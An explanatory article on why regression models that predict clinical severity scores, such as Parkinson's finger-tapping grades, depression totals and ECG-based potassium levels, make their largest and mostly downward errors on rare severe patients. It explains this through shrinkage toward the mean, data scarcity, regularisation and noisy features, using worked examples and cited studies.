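# Why clinical regression models make larger errors on rare severe cases

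## Severity scores and the datasets that models learn them from

A regression model predicts a number rather than a category. In medicine the number is often a severity score, which measures how ill a patient is, such as a motor score in Parkinson's disease or the concentration of potassium in the blood. Researchers build these models so that a home video or a heart tracing can substitute for an examination that is slow or hard to get. The models tend to be most accurate for patients with mild or typical scores. Errors are usually largest for severely ill patients, who are few in most datasets, and the predicted score for them is most often too low.

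### What goes in and what comes out

Parkinson's disease slows movement, which neurologists test by asking the patient to tap thumb and index finger together as fast and as wide as possible. Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI to Measure Parkinson's Disease Severity at Home*, had people do the test in front of a webcam. Software tracked the hand in each video and computed measurements, called features, such as the speed and width of the taps. The model takes these features as input and outputs a single number between 0 and 4.

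The second example estimates potassium concentration from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Potassium affects how the heart works, so its concentration affects the recording. In *Evaluating regression and probabilistic methods for ECG-based electrolyte prediction* (2024), von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues trained a neural network on about 290,000 ECGs from emergency departments in Stockholm. The network's input is the ten-second recording itself, as 8 channels of 4,096 readings each, rather than features picked by hand.

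Either task could also be treated as classification, in which a model chooses among categories. *Interpretable and Granular Video-Based Quantification of Motor Characteristics* (2025) reports classifiers for the same 0 to 4 finger-tapping score, using 485 videos from 74 patients. The argument for regression is that severity varies continuously even when it is recorded in steps. In *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical images with only coarse labels, such as mild or severe, then compared the outputs with finer expert assessments. Regression models matched the experts' rankings more closely than ordinary classifiers trained on the same labels.

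### Where the true scores come from

A model of this kind learns from examples with a known answer, and someone or something has to supply the answer.

For finger tapping, a human rater assigns the severity score. On the standard Parkinson's rating scale, 0 means normal tapping and 4 means the patient can barely do the task or cannot do it at all. The grades between depend on slowness, shrinking movements and interruptions. For example, one or two interruptions point to a 1, and more than five point to a 3. Islam and colleagues had three neurologists grade every video and normally used the grade that at least two of them agreed on.

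Depression scores usually come from patients' own answers. On the PHQ-8 questionnaire, patients score eight symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 3 each, so totals run from 0 to 24. *Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression Among Adults* (Terlizzi and Zablotsky, 2024) uses the usual cut-offs: 0 to 4 is none or minimal, 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, and 15 or more severe.

The laboratory test for potassium is by far the most reliable of these standards, but it is still an imperfect training label because the blood sample and the ECG are taken at different times. Von Bachmann and colleagues accepted pairs up to 60 minutes apart. A wider window would have included more patients but made the labels less reliable.

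### Why severe patients are scarce

Part of the reason is that severe illness is rarer than mild illness. In the 2022 US survey that Terlizzi and Zablotsky analysed, 78.6% of adults had no or minimal depressive symptoms, 13.9% had mild symptoms, 4.6% moderate and 2.9% severe. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about 29 severe cases. Villarroel and Terlizzi (2020) reported nearly the same severe share for 2019, 2.8%, in *Symptoms of Depression Among Adults*. There is also no natural break in the scores where "severe" begins. *Distributional patterns of item responses and total scores on the PHQ-9* analysed the answers of 5,372 US adults to a nine-question depression scale and found that total scores follow an exponential curve except at the low end. Along that curve, each extra point cuts the number of people by a roughly constant fraction.

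Hospital patients are sicker than the general public, but extreme values are still rare among them. Potassium in the Stockholm data averaged 3.99 mmol/l with a standard deviation of 0.50. *Dist Loss* (Nie, Tang and Hong, 2024), a paper on training methods that uses a different ECG dataset, classifies values of 3.5 or below and 5.5 or above as abnormal. In the Stockholm data, the lower limit is about one standard deviation below the average and the upper limit is about three above it, so abnormally high potassium is probably much rarer than abnormally low potassium.

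Research then loses more of the severe patients because some cannot manage to take part. *Participation of ethnic minorities in Parkinson's research*, an interview study, describes patients who save their limited "on time", the hours when medication works, for essential activities. It also cites earlier work in which severe motor symptoms kept people out of research. Interviews can show that this barrier exists, but not how many patients it excludes.

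Other studies exclude severe patients. Neurologists stage Parkinson's disease from I to V on the Hoehn and Yahr scale, and *Translating digital healthcare to enhance clinical management*, the protocol for a study that monitors patients with digital devices, limits enrollment to stages I to III. The stated reason is that people in stages IV and V have more trouble with daily activities and with thinking, which could make their mobility hard to monitor and the devices hard for them to use. A trial of yoga and expressive arts sets the same limit and also requires participants to be able to use the internet and a phone, tablet or laptop, according to its protocol, *Comparative Effects of Mindful Yoga and Expressive Arts on Perceived Stress*. Data from such studies include no late-stage patients, so reweighting the data cannot correct for their absence.

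Dropout further reduces the number of severe cases. Beyle, Glonnegger and colleagues (2018), in *The Multiple Object Test as a performance-based tool*, examined 131 Parkinson's patients but could reassess only 73 about three years later. The 58 who dropped out had been older at the start, with worse motor scores and a more advanced disease stage. Ten had died and 17 were too unwell. Home visits do not prevent these losses. In *Symptoms and Quality of Life in Late Stage Parkinson Syndromes*, interviewers went to the patients, yet about 36% of those with ordinary Parkinson's disease were no longer in the study a year later, as were more than half of those with two related diseases that progress faster. Dropout matters most for datasets that pool repeated visits, because later visits, when patients would be sickest, come mainly from those who stayed fairly well.

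Selection into a study can favour milder cases on some measures but not others. Gelissen, van den Bergh and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the validity of a Parkinson's care evaluation*, compared 920 volunteers with nearly all Dutch Parkinson's patients in regional hospital care. The volunteers were about four years younger but had lived with the disease for over a year longer.

### Five invented patients

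Developers divide their patients into a training set, on which they fit the model, and a test set, on which they measure its error. No patient should be in both, because two recordings of one person resemble each other and would make the model look more accurate than it is. Von Bachmann and colleagues used 70% of patients for development and kept 30% for testing. Splitting the data leaves even fewer severe cases on which to measure error. If 20% of the 1,000 adults above went into a test set, about six of those 200 people would be severely depressed.

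The table shows a test set of five invented patients with scores from 0 to 4. Error is predicted minus true score.

| Patient | Sex | True score | Predicted | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | Man | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Woman | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | Man | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Man | 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
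| Sum | | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

**Mean squared error** is the average of the squared errors, here 2.75 / 5 = 0.55. Most regression models learn by minimizing it on the training set. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, and patient E accounts for 82% of the total squared error.

**Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average distance between the predicted and true scores. Here it is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. MAE is the easier figure to read because it is in the units of the scale.

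**Signed bias** is the average error with its sign kept, −0.5 / 5 = −0.1. A negative value means underestimation.

**R²** is the share of the variation in true scores that the predictions account for. The true scores average 1.6, and their squared distances from 1.6 add up to 9.2. The squared prediction errors add up to 2.75, so R² is 1 − 2.75 / 9.2, or 0.70. A model that gave all five patients a score of 1.6 would have an R² of 0.

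None of the four figures shows what happened to patient E. The signed bias is close to zero because two small overestimates offset most of one large underestimate. Published models show similar gaps between average signed error and average absolute error. *Quantification and classification of potassium and calcium disorders with the electrocardiogram*, a review, lists a model by Corsi and colleagues with an average signed error of −0.09 mmol/l and an average absolute error of 0.46 mmol/l. MAE is also limited because it measures the size of an error but not where on the scale the error falls, as *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) describes.

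### Severity, subgroup and class

One way to check whether a model works equally well for everyone is to group patients by true severity score and compare the error across groups. In the table, patients with scores of 0 to 2 have an MAE of 0.25, and the one severe patient has an error of 1.5, six times as large.

Error by demographic subgroup is separate from error by severity. In the same table the MAE is 0.5 for both women and men, so an audit by sex would find no gap and would miss patient E. Differences in severity can also produce a gap between the sexes. Terlizzi and Zablotsky found severe depressive symptoms in 3.6% of women and 2.1% of men, so a model that did badly on severe cases could have a larger average error for women even if its predictions for a woman and a man with the same true score were equally good. Regulators' lists tend to combine the two kinds of subgroup. The US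 Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for makers of medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, names sex, age, race, ethnicity and "disease variables" in a single list of subgroups to analyse, according to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025).

In classification, class imbalance means that one category has many more examples than another, and the model performs poorly on the smaller one. Imbalanced regression is the equivalent problem for numerical values. Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*. They generated data whose true values clustered around 0 and 1, then trained one small neural network to classify the cluster and another to predict the value. They kept the number of examples near 1 fixed and added more near 0, up to twenty for each example near 1. The classifier's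 overall accuracy rose from 94% to 97%, while the share of rare cases it identified fell from 93% to 57%. The regression model's overall mean absolute error (MAE) fell from 0.10 to 0.05, while its MAE on the rare cluster rose from 0.09 to 0.90. Because the number of rare examples stayed the same, the worse results on them came from their shrinking share of the data.

Predicting scores that form two tight clusters is nearly a classification problem, but on most severity scales some patients have scores in between. Nie and colleagues stress that the distances between labels on these scales are meaningful. Predicting 3 for a patient whose true score is 4 is a smaller error than predicting 0, and a model can learn something about patients who score 4 from patients who score 3.

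### Why "balanced" has no obvious meaning

A classification dataset is balanced when every class has the same number of examples. A continuous score has no classes to count, so balance must be defined another way, and the share of severe cases depends on the definition. On the PHQ-8, ten of the 25 possible totals count as severe, so a dataset spread evenly over the totals would be 40% severe. A dataset with equal numbers in the four clinical bands would be 25% severe, and one that mirrored the US population would be 2.9% severe. Kowatsch and colleagues prove that a scale with no upper end cannot have an even spread, because infinitely many intervals of equal length cannot share a total probability of 1 equally.

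Benchmarks often divide the severity scale into narrow bins and count the training examples in each. A bin with fewer than 20 is labelled "few-shot", and one with more than 100 is labelled "many-shot". Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, object that these thresholds come from classification and are arbitrary for a continuous target. If 30 patients with potassium between 6.0 and 6.5 share one bin, that bin is above the few-shot threshold, but if the same range is split into five bins of six patients each, all five are few-shot.

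In the older approach, the user states which values matter. *Imbalanced Regression Pipeline Recommendation* (2025) treats a dataset as imbalanced when the user cares more about some values and the data contain too few of them. A relevance function gives every value a weight from 0 to 1, and a threshold chosen by the user separates "rare" cases from "normal" ones. Researchers still disagree about where the weights should come from. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) derives them by comparing the distribution of the data with a second distribution that expresses the priorities of the field, while *Instance Hardness-Based Relevance for Imbalanced Regression* (2026) bases them on how hard each case is to predict. Kowatsch and colleagues conclude that a dataset is balanced only relative to a stated relevance, and they note that every dataset is balanced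 in the degenerate case where relevance equals frequency in the data. Whether a dataset of clinical scores is balanced therefore depends partly on a medical judgement about which errors do harm.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that severe cases get larger errors because they are rare. For potassium, Nie and colleagues argue that most training examples lie in the normal range, so a model that minimises overall error shifts its predictions towards that range and misses the abnormal values. Kowatsch and colleagues' results on a dataset about abalone, a shellfish, fit this claim but don't establish it, because the rare values in that dataset are also the furthest from the typical one. Error was low at the common value of 10 and rose almost in a straight line above it, as examples became scarcer. A model that predicted 10 every time would produce the same straight line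 however many examples of high values there were.

The first rival explanation is distance from the mean. When the input leaves the answer uncertain, training on squared error draws the prediction towards an average. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) illustrates this effect for forecasting models. Another explanation is feature noise, random error in the input measurements, which may be worse in severe patients if, as Islam and colleagues suspect, strong tremor disturbs the hand tracking. The last is label noise, random error in the scores used as ground truth. It can be substantial when humans do the rating, and two of the neurologists in the finger-tapping study agreed on a video's grade only about half the time.

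## Theory: why minimising average error pulls severe predictions towards the mean

Patients with similar input data can have different severity scores. A model minimises squared error by predicting the average score of these patients, which is too low for the sickest of them. This would happen even if severe patients were common.

### Why the best prediction is an average

Suppose four patients have identical features, and their true scores are 20, 20, 30 and 50. A model that receives only the features has to output the same number for all four. If it outputs their average, 30, the squared errors are 100, 100, 0 and 400, which add up to 600. An output of 50 would be right for the sickest patient, but the total would rise to 2,200. The average gives the lowest possible total, so training on squared error leads the model to predict 30, which is 20 points too low for the sickest patient.

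A set of lecture notes by Kakade, *Introduction and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, contains a short general proof. Let m(x) be the average true score among all patients with features x. For any model,

expected squared error = average of (prediction − m(x))² + average variance of true scores around m(x)

No model can reduce the variance around m(x), because it comes from patients who share the same features but have different scores. The other term falls to zero when the prediction equals m(x), so m(x) is the best possible prediction.

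### From R² to the bias at each score

True scores vary partly because patients have different features and partly because patients with the same features still differ. The two variances add up:

variance of true scores = variance of m(x) + average variance around m(x)

R² is the predictions' share of this total, so when a model predicts m(x), the variance of its predictions is R² times the variance of the true scores. Unless R² is 1, the predictions are less spread out than the scores.

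Now plot the predictions against the true scores, with the true score on the horizontal axis, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of prediction and true score divided by the variance of the true scores. Each true score is m(x) plus a remainder. The remainder averages zero for every set of features, so it has no covariance with m(x). That leaves only the variance of m(x), which is R² times the variance of the true scores. Dividing by the variance of the true scores gives

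slope = R²

With an R² of 0.5, each extra point of true severity raises the prediction by half a point on average.

This result holds for any distribution of scores, but it describes only the best-fitting line. The average prediction at a particular score can lie above or below that line. If predictions and true scores are jointly normal (roughly, if their scatter plot forms an even, oval cloud), the average prediction lies on the line at every score, and

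expected bias at true score y = −(1 − R²)(y − mean)

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the same formula for ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model. They stress that its predictions are right on average among patients with the same features, but generally not among patients with the same true score.

### A worked example

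On a scale where the true scores have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, a patient with a true score of 45 is 25 points above the mean. If a model has an R² of 0.5, its average prediction for such patients is 20 + 0.5 × 25 = 32.5, which is 12.5 points too low.

Individual predictions also scatter around that average. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula for an ideal forecast under normality. In the notation used here, the variance of the predictions at any one true score is R²(1 − R²) times the variance of the true scores. In the example this is 0.25 × 100 = 25, a standard deviation of 5. The root mean squared error (RMSE) at each true score is then √(bias² + 25), in the units of the scale.

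| True score | Average prediction | Bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | +5 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 25 | −5 | 7.1 |
| 45 | 32.5 | −12.5 | 13.5 |

The RMSE over all patients is 7.1, a little over half the RMSE at a score of 45. About 1 patient in 160 has a true score of 45 or more, but only about 1 in 5,000 receives a prediction that high.

The same model looks unbiased when patients are grouped by their predicted score. Patients with a prediction of 32.5 have true scores that average 32.5, so a clinician who sees only the prediction has a fair estimate for them. But an auditor who selects patients with a true score of 45 will find that the model underestimated nearly all of them.

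Better models shrink their predictions less, but any imperfect model still shrinks them somewhat. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) makes this point about models that estimate household wealth from satellite images, where reported R² values approach 0.80. At that R², the average prediction for the patient at 45 would be 40.

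### The same bias with evenly spread scores

The derivation doesn't depend on the number of training patients. The function m(x) is the average over all possible patients with features x, so a model would learn it from unlimited data. The slope result also doesn't require severe scores to be rare.

An invented version of the finger-tapping task shows this. Suppose the five grades, 0 to 4, are equally common, and a video is equally likely to look two grades better than the patient's true grade, one better, accurate, one worse or two worse. Videos of grade 4 patients then look like anything from a 2 to a 6, where 5 and 6 mean worse than a typical grade 4. A video that looks like a 2 could come from a patient at any grade, so the best prediction is 2. One that looks like a 3 could come from grades 1 to 4, so the best prediction is their average, 2.5. Only a video that looks like a 6 must come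 from a grade 4 patient. The average prediction for grade 4 patients is therefore 3.0.

In this example, both R² and the slope are exactly 0.5. The MAE is 1.0 at grade 4 and 0.6 at grade 2, although the training data contain the same number of patients at each grade.

Severe patients do not always have the largest errors, even when the model underestimates them. If the videos were misleading by at most one grade, the average prediction at grade 4 would be 3.5. But the MAE there would be 0.5, compared with 0.67 at grade 2, because grade 4 cannot be confused with anything higher. With evenly spread scores, the severe end has the larger error only if the features are ambiguous enough.

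Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, found the same kind of shrinkage in an astronomy simulation. The slope of predicted against true values fell to 0.5 when the measured inputs contained enough error, even though the true inputs were evenly spread and the training labels had no errors.

### How common scores influence ambiguous cases

Rarity does make the underestimate worse. Bayes' rule shows how:

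probability of a score given the features ∝ probability of the features given the score × share of patients with that score

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well a score fits the patient's features, and the second is how common the score is in the training data. A score's frequency hardly matters when it is the only one that fits the features well, but when several scores fit about equally well, the common ones count most in the average.

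*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule to compare training on skewed data with training on balanced data. It assumes that patients with a given score have the same mix of features in both datasets. The probability a model gives a score then changes in proportion to that score's share of the training data. In the finger-tapping example, a video that looks like a 2 fits grades 0 and 4 equally well. If 40% of training patients are at grade 0 and 5% at grade 4, grade 0 becomes eight times as probable as grade 4, and the best prediction for that video drops from 2 to 1.1.

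The table compares the two training sets. The videos are equally ambiguous in both, and both models have learned from unlimited data.

| True grade | Average prediction, even grades | MAE, even grades | Share of patients, skewed grades | Average prediction, skewed grades | MAE, skewed grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 15% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
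| 3 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 10% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5% | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The skewed training set raises the MAE at grade 4 from 1.0 to 1.4. If the test patients have the same mix of grades as the training patients, the overall MAE falls from 0.80 to 0.67, so the model looks better. Most of the underestimate at grade 4 would remain even if severe patients were as common as patients at other grades. These numbers are invented, and the proportion could differ in a real task.

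Kowatsch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the training objective. They write the expected error as a sum over the scale, with the error at each score weighted by how common that score is. A change that reduces error at a common score and increases it at a rare one can therefore lower the total. This trade-off arises only when the model cannot predict both accurately, because the features are ambiguous or because the model is too simple or has too little data to tell the scores apart.

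### Training on absolute error instead

Some developers train models to minimise absolute error. The best prediction is then the median true score of patients with the same inputs, rather than the mean, as Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Under joint normality the median and mean are equal, so the model shrinks its predictions just as much.

The mean and median differ when the scores of similar-looking patients are skewed. If 70% of the patients with certain features score 1 and 30% score 4, the mean is 1.9 and the median is 1. Minimising absolute error would then give the lower prediction, which underestimates the severe patients by 3 points instead of 2.1. Clinical scores are often skewed this way, so switching to absolute error could make the underestimation worse.

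Gneiting's example is a simulated asset price that is usually low and occasionally very high. The median of its predictive distribution is 0.455 times the mean. One forecaster knows how volatile the price is each day and predicts the correct mean. Another predicts 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster has a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61). But the constant forecast has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97), even though it contains no information about any particular day.

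The median also helps to explain the large errors on the rare cluster in the simulation by Kowatsch and colleagues, where the network was trained on absolute error. If a case is even slightly more likely to belong to the common cluster at 0 than to the rare one at 1, the median lies near 0. With twenty common examples for each rare one, that would apply to nearly every ambiguous case, which fits the MAE of 0.90 on the rare cluster. Training on squared error would have produced predictions between the clusters.

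### When a shrunken prediction beats an unbiased one

Shrinkage lowers the average error, so a developer who removes it pays a price. Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, state when this is so. They start from a prediction that is right on average at every true score and multiply it by 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. The true scores have a mean of zero, so this moves every prediction towards the mean. The shrunken prediction has the lower expected squared error if

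c < (2 − 2R²) / (2 − R²)

In the proof, R² describes the original, unshrunken prediction, whose expected squared error is (1 − R²) times the variance of the true scores. For the shrunken prediction, the expected squared error is c² + (1 − c)²(1 − R²) times that variance. The c² term is the error added by the new bias, and the second term is smaller than the original 1 − R² because shrinkage also scales down the random error.

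For example, if the unbiased prediction has an R² of 0.5, any c below two-thirds reduces the error. The best choice is one-third, which raises R² to two-thirds. The slope of the shrunken prediction, 1 − c, is also two-thirds, matching the earlier result that slope equals R².

In the worked example with a mean of 20, doubling each prediction's distance from the mean removes the bias but increases the overall error. The average prediction for patients who score 45 becomes 45, but the scatter also doubles, from 5 to 10. The RMSE falls from 13.5 to 10 at a score of 45 and rises from 5 to 10 at the mean. Over all patients it rises from 7.1 to 10, which is no better than predicting 20 for everyone.

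The proposition compares an unbiased prediction only with scaled-down copies of itself. It does not prove that any particular training method finds the best amount of shrinkage.

### A simulation check

Lee and Chen also tested four common methods on simulated data. Two were lasso, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and kernel ridge regression, a penalised method that can fit curves. The other two, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees.

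The paper's opening illustration used a training set and a test set, each with 1,000 cases and 200 independent features. Every feature had a coefficient of 0.1, and the random noise had a variance of 1. Together the features contribute a variance of 200 × 0.1² = 2, so the highest possible R² is two-thirds. Even a perfect model's predictions, regressed on the actual values, would therefore have a slope of about two-thirds. All four methods overestimated low values and underestimated high ones, and this was more visible in the test data.

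The main experiments used ten features, with 100 cases for training and 100 for testing. Lee and Chen repeated each one 100 times, for one linear relationship and two curved ones. They measured how far the slope of predicted on true values fell short of 1, which they call the slope bias, and the average error in the highest and lowest quarters of true values. These are the results for the linear relationship:

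| Method | Slope bias, training | Slope bias, test | Bias in highest quarter, training | Bias in highest quarter, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| Lasso | 0.51 | 0.56 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| XGBoost | 0.02 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.32 | 0.75 | −0.32 | −0.77 |

In the lowest quarter of the test data, the biases were about the same size but positive, from 0.39 to 0.76. The curved relationships produced the same pattern, with test slope biases between 0.29 and 0.52. XGBoost had the smallest slope bias on both curved relationships but ranked third of four on the linear task, so no method was consistently the least biased.

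XGBoost's training results show why the bias has to be measured on new cases. On the linear task, the model fitted the noise as well as the signal, so its predictions for the training data were almost perfect (RMSE 0.02) and showed practically no shrinkage. On the test data, the RMSE was 0.71 and most of the slope was gone.

All four methods had the same data and therefore the same ideal slope, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.75 must come from the methods, for instance from their penalties or from how well they learn from only 100 cases. Lee and Chen do not state how much noise they added to the linear task, so we can't tell how much of the remaining bias even a perfect model would have. The simulation also can't separate the effect of rarity from that of distance from the mean, because the true values in the linear task follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values rare.

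### Comparing real models with the theory

By this formula, a clinical model with a published R² should underestimate severe patients by about (1 − R²) times their distance from the mean. If the underestimate is much larger, something other than ordinary shrinkage is probably involved. Models that predict age from brain scans come close to this baseline. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* reports a slope of 0.77 with an R² of 0.76, and *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* reports a correlation of −0.63 between error and age, where the theory predicts −0.60.

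Severity scores fit the assumptions less well than age does. Many are skewed and have fixed limits, so the bias may not be linear, and the formula may be least accurate at the severe end. A real model also only approximates m(x). If the clinic's patients differ from the training patients, the slope in the clinic may not equal R².

A trend in the errors is weak evidence of a faulty model. In *Comparing methods of measurement*, Bland and Altman (1995) show that such a trend appears even when two measuring devices are equally variable and have no real disagreement at high or low values. If the correlation between the devices is r, the expected correlation between their difference and the standard device's reading is −√((1 − r)/2). In their comparison of finger and arm blood pressure readings, r was 0.83, so the formula gives −0.29. The observed value was −0.14. When they plotted the same differences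 against the finger readings instead, the correlation was +0.44.

Choosing a model by its error on severe patients alone can also favour a bad model, because one that predicts high severity for everyone will do well on those patients. Lerch and colleagues simulated an ideal forecast and a bad one that added 2.5 to every ideal prediction, on a scale where the true values had a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the ideal forecast had an MAE of 0.64 and the bad one 2.51. Among the highest 5% of true values, the bad forecast had the lower MAE, at 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal one.

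Theory alone cannot determine how much of a real model's error comes from rarity. Puetz and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on nine sensor tasks and compared the ordinary MAE with a balanced version that weights every part of the scale equally. For airborne particles (PM10), where high values are rare, the balanced MAE was 4.4 times the ordinary one. For battery charge, which had the least imbalanced values of the tasks they plotted, it was only 6% higher, and the error stayed fairly even across the scale. This difference may not be due to rarity, because the battery predictions were also extremely accurate, with an MAE of about 0.005 on a scale that presumably runs from 0 to 1. When the features leave so little ambiguity, the theory predicts almost no shrinkage, whether or not extreme values are rare.

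## Theory: what scarcity, noisy features and noisy ratings each add

Even a model with unlimited training data underestimates severe patients' scores unless its features determine the score exactly. A shortage of severe patients adds to that error because the model must learn their typical score from few examples. Noisy features add to it by making patients harder to tell apart. Noisy ratings put some patients in the wrong severity band, so even a perfect model would appear wrong about them.

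### Few severe patients to learn from

Suppose the true scores of patients with certain features scatter around their average, m(x), with a standard deviation of 10. If a model estimates m(x) by averaging the scores of the n training patients who have those features, the variance of that estimate is 100/n, and the expected squared error for a new patient is 100 + 100/n. This is 101 with 100 such training patients and 120 with five, so the RMSE rises from about 10.0 to 11.0.

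In this simple case, having one-twentieth as many patients increases the error by less than 10%. The increase is larger for models that estimate many quantities. In linear regression, the added variance is roughly the variance of the scatter times the number of coefficients divided by n, so fitting ten coefficients to 50 patients adds as much error as estimating a mean from five patients.

Having few severe cases can make a model's predictions for them too high or too low. The five severe patients in one training set may happen to have unusually high scores, and those in another unusually low ones. Scarcity alone would therefore make severe predictions erratic but not consistently low. The consistent underestimates come partly from the methods developers use to keep predictions stable.

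One of these is regularisation, a penalty on large adjustments. Suppose a model already predicts typical patients well, and the severe group's average lies D points above what the model would otherwise predict. The model can add an adjustment d for that group, at a penalty of k × d². The adjustment that minimises squared error plus penalty is

d = D × n / (n + k)

If k is 20 and D is 2 points, the adjustment is 1.67 points for a group of 100 patients and 0.4 points for a group of five.

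Developers usually choose the size of the penalty by its effect on overall error, to which a few severe patients contribute little. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 patients includes five severe ones with a squared error of 4 each, and the other 995 average 0.25. Eliminating the severe patients' error would lower the total by 20, about as much as lowering everyone else's average from 0.25 to 0.23.

### A tree with at least 20 patients per leaf

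A decision tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. It predicts the average training score in the patient's leaf. Developers often set a minimum leaf size so that the tree can't memorise individual patients.

Suppose the minimum is 20, and only five training patients have a score of 4. The best the tree can do for them is a leaf with those five and 15 patients who score 3:

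(5 × 4 + 15 × 3) / 20 = 3.25

No patient can receive a higher prediction, even if the features identify the five severe patients perfectly. If 20 patients had a score of 4, the limit would disappear. A random forest averages many trees, so its limit is about the same for the same minimum leaf size.

Boosting, the method behind XGBoost, loosens the limit by adding trees together, with each new tree predicting the errors left by the earlier ones. After the first tree, predictions are 0.75 too low for the five severe patients and 0.25 too high for the 15 others in their leaf. If the second tree splits on a different feature, the five may share a leaf with 15 different patients, whose errors average zero. The average error in that leaf is 5 × 0.75 / 20, or 0.19, so the prediction for the severe patients rises to 3.44. Later trees can raise it further and correct the predictions for the 15 patients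 in the original leaf.

This works only if splits on different features group the severe patients with different patients. If every tree splits on the same feature and the five severe patients lie at its extreme end, any leaf that contains them also contains the next 15 patients. All 20 then get the same prediction, however many trees the model adds. Boosting programs also usually add only a fraction of each tree's output. Developers often stop adding trees when overall error stops improving, which may happen while predictions for the severe patients are still getting better.

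Developers can estimate how much a larger sample would help. *Representation Matters* (2021) varied each group's share of a fixed-size training set and fitted a curve relating a group's accuracy to its number of examples. It also simulated using a small pilot dataset to decide which groups to sample next. Developers could try the same approach on severity bands, although according to the paper, such a simple curve is likely to fail in some settings.

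### How noisy features flatten the slope

Suppose a recorded feature equals its true value plus random noise, and the noise is unrelated to the true value and to the patient's score. The slope of a line fitted to score against feature is their covariance divided by the variance of the feature. Noise doesn't change the covariance, because it is unrelated to the score. But it does increase the variance of the feature, so

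fitted slope = true slope × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The fraction on the right is the **reliability ratio**, and the flattening is called regression dilution. The slope flattens by 1% when the standard deviation of the noise is one-tenth that of the true values, by 10% when it is one-third, and by 50% when the two are equal.

Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley (2010), in *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, illustrate this with four imaginary people whose blood pressure perfectly predicts the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. The slope is 1.00 without noise, 0.71 when each blood pressure reading is off by 10 mm Hg in either direction, and 0.38 when each is off by 20. These values match the formula if the true blood pressures have a variance of 250, since 250/350 is 0.71 and 250/650 is 0.38. Real blood pressure data behave similarly. In a study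 that Hutcheon and colleagues cite, the hazard of cardiovascular disease rose by 2.0% per mm Hg when researchers used one home reading, and by 3.5% when they used the average of eight.

Researchers can estimate the reliability ratio by measuring some patients twice. If the noise in the two readings is independent, the correlation between them equals this ratio. *Correcting for regression dilution bias* (Frost and Thompson, 2000) compares six ways of calculating a correction factor from repeat measurements.

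Neither a larger sample nor a more flexible model removes the flattening. A larger sample makes the estimates "more precisely wrong", in the words of Hutcheon and colleagues. To test a flexible model, Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 simulated cases with noisy inputs. The slope of predicted on true values was about 0.9 when the true values varied three times as much as the noise, 0.5 when they varied equally and 0.1 when the true values varied about a third as much. Linear regression gave the same slopes, and changing the strength of regularisation made no difference.

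As in the earlier astronomy simulation, neither scarce extremes nor noisy labels were present, and Ting concludes that the flattening has nothing to do with them. They don't cause it, but the mix of patients still affects its size. If the true values and the noise each have a variance of 100, the ratio of true to total variance is 0.5. Recruiting more patients from both ends of the scale could double the true variance to 200, which would raise the ratio to 0.67.

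The earlier result that slope equals R² already includes the effect of feature noise. For example, a single feature might explain 80% of the variation in scores if it were measured perfectly. If its reliability ratio is 0.75, R² falls to 0.60, and the expected underestimate is 40% of the patient's distance from the mean.

### Why the flattened slope is still the best one for prediction

An epidemiologist who wants to know how strongly blood pressure affects the heart needs the true slope, but a prediction model predicts better with the flattened one, because the readings it receives in use are as noisy as those in its training data. Some very high readings are partly due to chance. In a large population with a mean of 140 mm Hg and a reliability ratio of 0.71, people with a reading of 170 would have a true average of about 161. The flattened slope allows for this difference, whereas applying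 the true slope to the reading of 170 would give a prediction that is too high on average.

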